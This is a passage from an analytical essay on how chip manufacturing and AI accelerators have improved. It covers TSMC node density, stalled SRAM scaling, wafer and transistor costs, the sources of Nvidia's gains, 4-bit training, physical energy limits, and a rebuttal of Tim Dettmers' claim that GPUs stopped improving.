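Even taken at face value, the stated gains have become much smaller. N7 packed three times as much logic (the circuits that do the computing) into a given area as N16 had about three years earlier, a gain of 44% a year. From N3E in 2023 to A14 in 2028, stated logic density rises by about 44% (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), or 8% a year. Power at the same speed falls by 44–51% over those five years. Dennard scaling, at one generation every two years, would have cut the energy of each switch by 92% in the same time and also raised clock speed. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND* that progress in density, power and cost has "slowed to a crawl". That is fair for density and cost, but roughly halving power in five years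 is a real gain for anyone who runs a data centre.

More money can quickly increase output from an existing process, but it cannot make the next process arrive much sooner. Wei told investors in July 2026 that developing a process such as A14, building the factories and raising output now takes five to seven years in all. TSMC is also waiting to adopt the most advanced printing machines, known as High-NA EUV, which Intel has designed 14A to be able to use. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on TSMC's October earnings call, quotes Wei as saying that TSMC plans to introduce them in 2030, when the technology will be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

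### Memory cells that have stopped shrinking

The densities in the table do not show the large difference between logic and memory. Chips hold the data they are about to use in static random-access memory (SRAM), which sits beside the logic and responds much faster than separate memory chips. Each SRAM cell stores one bit, usually with six transistors.

The smallest SRAM cell at TSMC's 5nm node, which entered production in 2020, measured 0.021 square micrometres. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported the same size for N3E, and TSMC's *Memory* gives the same size for N2. Intel's 18A cell is also that size, according to IEEE Spectrum (2025).

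TSMC still raised memory density by about 10% at N2, mostly by giving less space to the circuits that read and write the cells. Even removing all the supporting circuits, which is impossible, would add only about a quarter more. Each cell occupies 0.021 square micrometres, so a square millimetre could hold at most 47.6 million cells, and TSMC already fits 38.1 million bits into that area. According to IEEE Spectrum, the chip-design firm Synopsys reached the same density on the previous generation of transistors, though with a slower memory. The new transistor was therefore not essential for density, even if it helps with speed.

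Designers who want much more memory close to the arithmetic units must now give it more silicon area. They can make the chip larger, leave less room for logic, or put the memory on a separate die.

### Wafer prices and the cost of a transistor

For most of the industry's history, a wafer made on a new process cost somewhat more but held about twice as many transistors, so each transistor became cheaper. Wafer prices have since risen much faster. TechSpot reports that a 28nm wafer cost about $3,000 in 2014 and that TSMC might charge $30,000 for a 2nm one. It adds that, by some accounts, the cost per transistor has hardly changed since 28nm.

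SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that N3E fits about 56% more transistors into an area than 5nm but costs about 35% more per wafer. This makes each transistor about 15% cheaper, which the firm called the weakest improvement of any major process in more than 50 years. The saving applies only to logic. If SRAM, which does not shrink, takes up half the area of a 5nm chip, the N3E version has 0.5 ÷ 1.56 + 0.5 = 82% of the old area. At 35% more per wafer, that chip costs about 11% more, assuming the same share of chips work.

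TSMC does not publish its prices, so whether a transistor costs more at N2 than at 3nm depends on which reported wafer price is right. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives about $30,000 for N2 and $18,000 to $20,000 for 3nm. With 1.15 times the density, a 50% higher price makes each transistor 30% more expensive. PhoneArena relays a later report of $22,000 to $24,000 for N2, only 10–20% above 3nm, which would keep the cost per transistor within about 4% of its 3nm level. HWCooling also gives a rumoured price of $45,000 for an A16 wafer.

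In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) estimates that manufacturing a billion transistors in a large AI chip costs about $5.40 at TSMC's 5nm node and about $11 at A16. Bajarin is more confident in the increase than in the exact amounts, which depend on many estimates. One cause is that factories have become more expensive. Capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5nm, compared with $28 billion to $30 billion at N2 and A16, partly because the new transistors and power wiring make much of the older equipment useless.

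High wafer prices reflect TSMC's profit margin as well as the difficulty of manufacturing. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so its production costs were less than a third of what customers paid. Sohail (2026) reports in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* that the planned increase includes mature processes, for which TSMC finished shrinking the transistors long ago. Wafer prices could fall without any technical advance if competition grew or demand weakened.

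Transistor cost matters less for AI accelerators than for phones. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars, has 208 billion transistors. They cost about $1,100 to make at Bajarin's 5nm figure and would cost about $2,300 at the A16 figure. Memory and assembly add to the manufacturing cost, but a doubling in transistor cost would still raise the price by only a few per cent if Nvidia passed it on. AI companies can therefore afford new nodes that makers of cheaper products might skip. The main benefit of these nodes is lower power use.

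### How far processors slowed

Programs that run one instruction after another had already stopped gaining speed from rising clock rates, and slower progress in manufacturing reduced their remaining gains. In Hennessy and Patterson's series, annual performance growth fell from 52% before 2003 to 23% from 2003 to 2011, 12% from 2011 to 2015 and only about 3.5% after that. Performance takes about 20 years to double at 3.5% a year, compared with 20 months at 52%.

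The final figure overstates the slowdown. It covers only the few years after 2015, when Intel was reselling the Skylake core at 14nm and had little competition. When 10nm chips arrived in quantity, Intel claimed their new core did 18% more work per clock cycle than Skylake's. AMD, Intel's main rival, claimed gains of 13% in 2022 and 16% in 2024 for its cores. Together these gains come to about 7% a year, before any increase in clock speed. They are the makers' own averages over programs they selected, but they suggest that Intel's manufacturing trouble had temporarily held processors back. Even so, 7% is far below the earlier 52%, and no manufacturer has come near that rate since.

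### Is Nvidia's yearly schedule a new tick-tock?

Nvidia introduced Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024, then moved to yearly releases: an improved Blackwell in 2025, Rubin in 2026, an improved Rubin planned for 2027 and Feynman planned for 2028. The pace looks like tick-tock, and Blackwell was much like a tock, since both it and Hopper use variants of TSMC's 4nm-class process, which TSMC describes as an enhanced version of 5nm.

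Most of Blackwell's gain therefore came from design and from more silicon. A Blackwell accelerator joins two large chips, while a Hopper accelerator has one. The B200, one of the first Blackwell products, has a peak of about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which is 2.3 times that of the H100 but only about 14% more per chip. Blackwell also added a faster 4-bit number format.

Nvidia does not follow tick-tock's main rule, though, which was to alternate new designs with new processes to keep their risks separate. Hopper and Rubin each combined a new design with a process that Nvidia had not used for its data-centre accelerators before. This was less risky than it would have been for Intel, because Nvidia could wait for a process to mature while other companies used it first. TSMC had been making 5nm chips for about two years when Hopper appeared, and 3nm chips for more than three years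 when Rubin, which uses a 3nm process, entered production. Phone makers had bought most of the early output, while TSMC was still raising its yields.

Nvidia also does not need a new manufacturing process every year to keep its yearly release schedule. From Hopper to Rubin, its accelerators advanced one full node in four years. The improved versions in between resemble the optimization step in the model Intel adopted in 2016. Unlike Intel's releases, Nvidia's have not stalled for lack of a new process, because Nvidia could keep increasing the silicon in each product and changing how its chips did arithmetic.

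Feynman may depend more on new manufacturing. 凤凰网's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026), a supply-chain report, predicts that it will arrive in the second half of 2028 on A16, with chips stacked on top of one another. TSMC is aiming A16 at AI and other high-performance chips first, so phone makers will not have tested it beforehand, though its transistors come from N2, which they do use. Industry sources cited in 魏's *台積電A16產能塞爆 傳輝達Feynman為此改設計* claim that even Nvidia cannot get enough A16 capacity and has redesigned Feynman to use A16 only for its most critical chips. The rest would use N3P, a 3nm process that entered volume production in 2024. TSMC declined to comment.

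## Where the gains of AI accelerators have come from

In his talk *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2024), compared the company's K20X accelerator of 2012 with its B200 of 2024. Peak speed for running AI models rose about 5,000-fold, from 3.94 trillion to 20,000 trillion operations a second, and Dally credited five sources whose effects multiply. In an earlier talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) compared the K20X with the H100, which peaked at 4,000 trillion operations a second, a gain of about 1,000-fold.

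| Source of gain | K20X to H100 (2023 talk) | K20X to B200 (2024 talk) | Share of the B200 gain, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | × 16 | × 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | × 12.5 | × 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | × 2.5 | × 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | × 2 | × 2 | 8% |
| Die size | – | × 2 | 8% |
| Product | × 1,000 | × 4,800 | 100% |

The manufacturing process contributed the least of the three main sources, even though Nvidia moved from 28nm to a 4nm-class node in those years. Speed grew fivefold from the H100 to the B200, and nearly all of that gain came from using half as many bits per number and twice as much silicon.

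Dally's estimate of how much the manufacturing process contributed is probably low. The node names suggest a sevenfold improvement (28 ÷ 4), but in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a transcript of a later talk, Dally credits the process only with its effect on performance per watt. That measure makes sense for chips limited by power, but it leaves out the space that smaller transistors free up. The K20X has about 7 billion transistors, while each of the B200's two dies has 104 billion, more than any 28nm die could have held. Some of the gains that Dally credits to design therefore also needed the smaller transistors.

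### Peak speed, useful speed and power

Dally's chart uses the fastest number format each chip supports, which is 32-bit for the K20X and 4-bit, with matrices that are half zeros, for the B200. For matrices without those zeros, the B200's peak falls from 20,000 to 10,000 trillion operations a second. It halves again with 8-bit numbers and once more with 16-bit numbers, to about 2,500 trillion (2,250 trillion in the standard version). A 16-bit training run at 40% utilisation therefore gets about a twentieth of the speed shown in the chart.

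The B200's peak speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic is about 570 times the K20X's speed in 32-bit arithmetic. Part of that gain reflects a poor starting point, since Nvidia designed the K20X for graphics and scientific computing. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, tracked many AI chips at a fixed 16 bits and found that performance grew 36% a year, or 40-fold over 12 years. Rahman counted the gains from AI number formats and matrix units on top of that growth.

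Energy efficiency rose less than speed. Dally puts the efficiency gain at 1,250-fold, so the power of one accelerator must have risen about fourfold. *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022) lists 300 watts for Kepler (2012), Pascal (2016) and Volta (2017), and 400 for Ampere (2020). The H100 uses 700 watts. A fourfold rise from Kepler's 300 watts implies 1,200 for the B200, or 600 per die. Almost all of the increase came after 2017, when designers had already made the largest single improvement to the instructions. A data centre with a fixed electricity supply can therefore use only the 1,250-fold gain, because the 5,000-fold figure measures speed per chip.

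### Matrix instructions

To carry out each instruction, a processor has to fetch it, decode it and fetch the numbers it applies to. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on a GPU, with all figures adjusted to the 45nm node. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a third takes only 1.5 picojoules. A GPU that needs a separate instruction for every multiply-add therefore uses 95% of the combined energy on overhead. Ordinary processors are far less efficient, and Dally gives the example of an instruction that uses 250 picojoules to perform an addition that itself takes 0.032.

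Nvidia's answer was to make each instruction do more.

| Instruction | Energy for the arithmetic | Overhead | Overhead as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 95% |
| Four multiply-adds (dot product) | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 pJ | 30 pJ | 16% |

The 16-bit matrix instruction multiplies two 4 × 4 tables of numbers and adds the result to a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Including overhead, it uses 140 picojoules for these 128 operations, or 1.1 picojoules per operation. The single multiply-add uses 31.5 picojoules for two operations, or 15.8 picojoules per operation. That is about 14 times as much energy per operation as the matrix instruction uses, close to Dally's factor of 12.5.

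Nvidia introduced this instruction with Volta and marketed it as tensor cores. Volta's V100 reached 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 21 trillion for Pascal's P100 a year earlier. Both used 300 watts, and Dally counts both as 16nm chips. The V100's die was about a third larger, which explains only a small part of the sixfold gain.

Little gain remains from reducing overhead. According to *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, energy overhead on current GPUs is down to about 11%, so removing all of it would allow only about 12% more arithmetic for the same energy (1 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 1.12).

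### Number formats

Multiplying shorter numbers takes much less energy because, as in long multiplication by hand, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the work to about a quarter. In the 45nm figures that Dally uses, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2, a ratio of 15.5, close to the 16 expected from halving the bits twice. Using shorter numbers saves less in addition, where energy is roughly proportional to the number of bits.

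Dally's factor of 32 for number formats is less certain than the total. The quadratic rule would give a factor of 64 for the three halvings from 32 bits to 4. Actual chips, like the H100, usually gain only a factor of two per halving, which would give 8, partly because the work of moving numbers around the chip falls only in proportion to their length. The remaining factor of four between 8 and 32 must come from changes that Dally's list does not separate out, such as giving more of the chip to arithmetic.

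Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. In the format that Blackwell supports, these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Real networks contain numbers of very different sizes, so the chip stores a shared scale factor for each small block of numbers. In NVFP4, Nvidia's version, a block has 16 numbers and an 8-bit scale, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average. If the largest number in a block is 0.12, the scale is 0.02 and the available values are 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.12. A value of 0.05 has to become 0.04 or 0.06, an error of 20%. MXFP4, an older format, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales, so its errors are larger.

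Only two more halvings are possible, from four bits to two and then to one, and they would save less than the earlier ones. With the same scale factors, which add half a bit per number, going from four bits to two would reduce storage from 4.5 bits per number to 2.5, a factor of 1.8, and leave each number only four possible values before scaling.

Nvidia has so far tried to make better use of four bits. Its Rubin generation still multiplies the same 16 values but has a new type of scale factor. Dally has also proposed logarithmic numbers, spaced so that each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. A 4-bit logarithmic format has a worst-case rounding error of 9%, compared with 13% for a similar floating-point format. Such changes make four bits usable for more tasks, but they don't bring another 32-fold gain in speed.

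### Training with 4-bit numbers

Training a model in four bits is harder than running a finished one, because training adds up many small corrections and rounding errors can accumulate. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in four bits, and trained an 8-bit version for comparison. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was about three points worse at coding, which Nvidia suspected was noise.

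Nvidia used four bits for most of the linear layers, which do most of the multiplication, but kept 16% of them in 16 bits and stored the main copy of the parameters in 32 bits. When it moved every linear layer to four bits, training diverged, meaning that the loss began to rise. Keeping some of the arithmetic at higher precision limits the speed-up. If 85% of the arithmetic runs four times as fast as in 16 bits and the rest runs no faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 2.8 times. For the GB300, a later Blackwell product whose 4-bit peak is six times its 16-bit peak, the same calculation gives 3.4 times.

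Better methods have not removed this limit. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best techniques from several earlier recipes, but its 8-billion-parameter model still diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer was in four bits. With the last 15% of the network in 16 bits, the model completed training on 1 trillion tokens, and its loss was less than 1.2% higher than that of a fully 16-bit model. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the gap was below 0.81%.

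In the same study, the ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Short tests are therefore poor evidence about long training runs. One such test is in *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026). After 160 billion tokens, the loss of a 16-billion-parameter model was 0.61% higher with MXFP4 than with 16-bit numbers, and 0.29% higher with 8-bit numbers.

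The largest published example is Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model that passes each token through only a few of its many groups of parameters, using 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters per token. Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4, again with the last 15% of the network and several other parts in higher precision. To measure the effect of the four-bit format, Nvidia took copies of the model at three points, trained each for another 74 billion tokens in 16 bits, and found an average gap in loss below 0.4%. This test is indirect because the copies had done all their earlier training in four bits, and no version was trained in 16 bits from the start. The run also diverged, but switching to 16 bits did not fix it, so the number format was probably not the cause.

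Training Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token. That is a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Four-bit training therefore works at large scale, though no one has published a result at the scale of the largest current models. The reduction in quality looks acceptable. If loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05, as early studies of language models found, a developer can make up for a 1% higher loss with about 22% more computation, which is much less than the speedup from four-bit training.

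Some developers use four bits mainly to save memory. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes rounding a model's expert weights to four bits late in training so that the model would adapt to the loss of precision. The chips converted the weights back to eight bits for the arithmetic and used the 4-bit weights directly only when generating text. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking also have 4-bit experts but keep attention (the part that relates tokens to one another), the embeddings and the output layer in higher precision.

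Measured gains in running models are also below the peak figures. *VR-SparseQuant* (Khaki, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 4-bit method made matrix multiplication on Rubin chips 1.7 to 3.1 times as fast as in 16 bits, and a mixture-of-experts layer 1.4 to 2.7 times as fast. Simpler 4-bit methods were somewhat faster but less accurate. In the same paper, rounding a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to four bits by the simplest method lowered its score on a mathematics competition from 87.8% to 58.9%. The score was 67.8% with the paper's method and 80.0% with an existing technique that protects the most sensitive weights.

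### Sparsity

Many parameters in a trained network are close to zero, so multiplying by them barely changes the result. Since Ampere, Nvidia's chips have supported a fixed pattern called 2:4 sparsity. The developer sets two of every four neighbouring values to zero, and the chip stores the other two with their positions and multiplies only those two values. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications in its quoted peak speed, which doubles the figure.

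The factor of two applies only to matrices pruned in this way without harming the model. None of the 4-bit training recipes above includes such pruning. Dally wrote in 2022 that getting a real energy saving from sparsity was "surprisingly difficult", because handling irregular data can easily use more energy than the skipped arithmetic saves. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026) reports the same warning. GPUs are efficient because their work is regular, and sparser patterns would need more control circuits and data routing.

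Sparsity may offer further gains. So far developers have mostly pruned the weights, the network's fixed parameters. According to NVIDIA's *Wide Horizons*, Dally sees room for greater sparsity both there and in the activations, the values that pass from layer to layer. Khaki and colleagues instead used the 2:4 pattern in activations to improve accuracy. They represented each set of activations as the sum of two sparse sets, so that the second could correct the largest rounding errors of the first. Each sparse set needs half the multiplications of an ordinary dense one, so the method doesn't reduce the total.

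Mixture-of-experts models get a much larger saving without the 2:4 pattern. Nemotron 3 Ultra skips 90% of its parameters for each token, but it skips them in whole blocks, so the remaining multiplications are regular. This saving comes from the model's design, so older chips can use it too.

### Larger packages

A lithography machine can expose only a limited area of a wafer at once, about 858 square millimetres. The H100's die, at 814 square millimetres, was already close to that limit. The B200 has two dies, each nearly the maximum size, joined by a link that carries 10 terabytes a second so software can treat them as one GPU. Dally admitted that Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" by counting them as one.

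Nvidia can join four or more dies in the same way, as far as packaging and cooling allow. But each added die needs its own silicon and electricity, so the gain is close to that of buying another chip. The customer also gets a much faster connection between the dies than separate chips would have.

### What Dally expects next

In 2024 Dally forecast about another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, and a further 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and specialised models. Efficiency grew by about 81% a year from 2012 to 2024, fast enough for a tenfold gain in only four years. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers is more pessimistic and argues that the one-off gains are already used up.

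Dally's forecast leaves out the manufacturing process, where targets for nodes up to 2028 imply roughly one more doubling in performance per watt. The other sources of improvement are less certain. Instructions can add at most 12%, and sparsity has delivered less than expected before. Most of a tenfold gain would have to come from moving less data or using less energy to move it. Computer Weekly quotes Dally's estimate that an NVFP4 multiply-add takes about 10 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule), while fetching the data from external memory takes about 1,000 times as much energy.

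An experimental Nvidia chip gives some support to the forecast. Made at 5nm, it performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule when half of its inputs were zero. The B200's headline speed at 1,200 watts works out to about 17 trillion per joule. But the experimental chip measured only 0.153 square millimetres and did not have to support a large external memory. It also reached this efficiency at 0.46 volts, its lowest voltage, where its clock ran at about 152 MHz, compared with 1,760 MHz at full voltage. A data centre could run its chips at low voltage too, but it would need more than ten times as much silicon for the same speed.

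### The physical floor

Landauer's limit is the best-known lower limit on the energy of computing. Erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, where kT is the thermal energy that also limits how sharply a transistor switches off. Switching a present-day logic gate takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, more than 30,000 times as much, so Landauer's limit is a poor guide to what chipmakers can achieve. A transistor also needs an energy barrier higher than Landauer's minimum, or thermal noise would flip its state too often.

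Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, looked for a more realistic floor. They considered chips of the present kind with 4-bit arithmetic, and added the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

| Quantity | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
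| N, transistors switched (and wires charged) per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| C, capacitance of a metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| L, length of wire per transistor | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The range for N is based on a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. If only a tenth of them switch in each multiplication, N is 30. If all of them switch and the control circuits need ten times as many again, N is 3,000. Ho and colleagues left out leakage because they expect it to be negligible in well-designed future transistors.

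With every quantity at the middle of its range (on a logarithmic scale), switching and wiring each take about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which gives roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. The mean is lower because in most draws one of the two energies is well above its middle value and makes up most of the total.

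Ho and colleagues compared this limit with the H100, which performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP per joule. They assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, which puts the 16-bit limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, giving a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. They cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of GPUs at a fixed 32 bits. At that pace, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years.

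The factor of 16 makes a large difference to the result. At 1,200 watts, the B200 performs about 8 × 10¹² dense 4-bit FLOP per joule and a quarter as many at 16 bits. The limit is therefore about 560 times the B200's efficiency at 4 bits, but only about 140 times its efficiency at 16 bits.

Much of this room for improvement depends on advances that the industry does not expect soon. The 2022 edition of the industry's roadmap projects supply voltages of 0.6 volts, no improvement in wire capacitance, and transistor spacing that shrinks by only a fifth by 2037. These are the table's least favourable values for V, C and L. With these values and N at 300, the formula gives about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, roughly 30 times the B200's efficiency.

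The estimate applies to digital chips that lose the energy of each switch as heat. Reversible circuits, which recover some of that energy, could exceed it, as could optical or analog computing, but none of these can yet match ordinary accelerators. The limit for a whole chip would be lower, because the only wires the estimate counts are the short ones inside the arithmetic units, and it leaves out the energy used to move data to and from memory. By Dally's figure of 10 femtojoules per multiply-add, the arithmetic alone already runs at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, about 1/25 of the limit. The B200 as a whole uses roughly 25 times as much energy per operation as the arithmetic alone, so most of its power goes to something other than multiplying and adding.

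## The argument that accelerators have stopped improving, and the replies

In December 2025 the AI researcher Tim Dettmers published an essay titled *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let models run with fewer bits per number. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) recounts that he left that field in 2024, partly because research on efficiency was running into diminishing returns. In the December essay he applies the same judgement to hardware as a whole. He argues that GPUs have stopped improving in any way that matters, so developers will soon be unable to scale AI further. A week later Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the company Together AI, replied that developers were using only a small part of the speed of the chips they already had.

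### Dettmers' case

Dettmers starts from the point that to compute anything useful, a chip has to fetch information from a distance and then combine it locally. Smaller transistors make the combining much more efficient but help less with the fetching, which he says takes resources that grow with the square of the distance. His example is a processor's caches, the small memories on the chip. The first-level and third-level caches use the same technology, but the third-level cache is slower because it is larger and further from the arithmetic units. Dettmers writes that a designer could easily build a chip with a peak of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s but could not supply it with data.

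The square law holds for the delay along a plain wire, whose resistance and capacitance both grow with its length. Designers insert amplifiers to make the delay roughly proportional to distance, and the energy is proportional to distance with or without them. Dally's estimate that fetching data from external memory takes about 1,000 times the energy of a 4-bit multiply-add is enough to support the premise without the square law.

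The next premise is that linear progress needs exponential resources: each equal step forward takes a multiple of the resources used for the one before. Dettmers points to particle physics, where increasingly expensive experiments have settled less and less, and to research in general, where most new ideas refine old ones. Language models show this pattern too. Early studies found that loss scales with training compute raised to the power −0.05, and at that rate halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. But a small fall in loss can come with a large gain in what a model can do.

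Dettmers then claims that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". He attributes the later gains to features designers can add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory (HBM, stacked memory placed beside the chip), a unit that moves blocks of data in the background, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. His research identified the best formats at these sizes, and he expects any further change to trade speed against memory.

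Half of the features on the list were already in the V100, Nvidia's best accelerator in early 2018, so only the other half can explain progress since then. According to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Nvidia introduced 16-bit arithmetic and HBM in its data-centre GPUs with Pascal in 2016, and tensor cores with Volta in 2017.

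Dettmers thinks racks, the cabinets in which dozens of accelerators share fast links, can still improve somewhat. Better racks help most with the key-value cache, the stored intermediate results that let a model continue a text without reprocessing all of it. He expects these gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. After that, he expects little improvement except from better HBM and packaging.

He argues that as long as GPUs improved exponentially, they offset the exponential growth in demand for computing, so developers could advance at a roughly steady cost. Without those improvements, in his view, the cost grows exponentially, so he gives scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

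Chip improvements have never kept up with demand for computing, however. Training compute for leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, far faster than any estimate of price-performance growth. If a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, the cost of the computing in a leading training run grows 2.8-fold a year (4.2 ÷ 1.49). If chips stop improving, it grows 4.2-fold. After two years, the cost is 8 times as large in the first case and 18 times in the second. A halt in chip progress would therefore make money run out sooner. This is a serious economic limit, whereas Dettmers calls further scaling physically infeasible.

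He also compares computing to biology, arguing that human intelligence has reached a physical limit because a pregnant woman could not supply the energy for a child with a larger brain, and that digital computing is close to its own limit. But a data centre can draw on a power grid. Even with pessimistic values, the formula of Ho and colleagues allows a roughly 30-fold gain in energy efficiency over the B200, though it covers only the arithmetic units.

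The essay's title makes a broader claim than its argument about chips supports. By AGI, Dettmers means a system that can do everything people do, including physical work, which he criticises people in the San Francisco Bay Area for leaving out. He is pessimistic about robots because data from the physical world is expensive to collect and because factories have already automated the jobs that are profitable to automate. Faster GPUs would not change either of these. Hendrycks and colleagues define human-level AI in terms of cognitive work, and under that definition Dettmers's conclusion depends on his premises about computing.

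### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI has tested price-performance against actual purchases. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it added up the peak performance of all the chips sold and divided by the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

The series covers 24 accelerators and gives more weight to chips that sell widely. Performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second, in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year (with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%), or a doubling about every 1.7 years.

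A chip's bit-operation rate is its peak operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number. The H100's rate is about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because it does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The measure therefore leaves out most of the gain from smaller number formats, which makes it a fair test of Dettmers' claim.

The GB300 is a partial exception because its 4-bit arithmetic is unusually fast, and its bit-operation rate is 1.5 times as high at 4 bits as at 16. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's 2016 P100, a ratio that fits only the GB300's 4-bit rate. Refitting the trend to Epoch AI's quarterly figures using the GB300's 16-bit rate lowers the growth from 49% to about 40% a year.

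Growth was also uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar rose only 6% a year, because most spending went to the same chip, the H100. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The 49% average covers three years with one large change of generation, and three years without one would have given a much lower figure. The statistical interval does not fully reflect this.

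| Chip and date of price | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|
| P100, 2016 | 0.06 |
| A100, late 2023 | 0.65 |
| H100, early 2023 | 0.80 |
| H100, late 2025 | 1.00 |
| GB200, late 2025 | 1.76 |
| GB300, late 2025 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2, late 2025 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e, late 2025 | 5.88 |

The V100 is not among the 24 chips, but Epoch AI's figures for the accelerators before and after it give a range for the improvement since then. The GB300 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 and 3.6 times as much as the A100 of 2020. The V100's peak of 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second allows a closer estimate. The GB300's best bit-operation rate is 30 times the V100's, and Epoch AI's ratios imply prices of about $42,000 for the GB300 and $7,700 for the P100, in 2025 dollars. If performance per dollar had not improved since 2018, the V100 would have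 sold for about $1,400, less than a fifth of the price of the P100 it replaced. If it sold for between one and two times the P100's price, the GB300 offers 5.5 to 11 times as many bit-operations per dollar, or 3.6 to 7.3 times as many when both chips run at 16 bits.

So performance per dollar did not peak in 2018, though Dettmers would have a stronger case if he had said that its growth slowed. It rose about tenfold in the four years from the P100 to the A100, which included the introduction of tensor cores, and 3.6-fold in the five years from the A100 to the GB300. In early 2023 an H100 gave only 27% more performance per dollar than an A100 bought in the same quarter, so anyone who judged by that generation had good reason to think that progress had nearly stopped.

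Much of the recent gain also comes from lower prices. Epoch AI's figures imply about $37,000 for a GB200, which has two dies, compared with $26,000 for a single-die H100 in 2025. Each GB200 die is about 26% faster than an H100 at 16 bits and costs about 28% less. Together these account for the whole 76% improvement (1.26 × 1.39), and the lower price contributes more than the higher speed. But Nvidia can cut its price per die only until its margin is gone, so a price cut is poor evidence that designers can keep making accelerators better.

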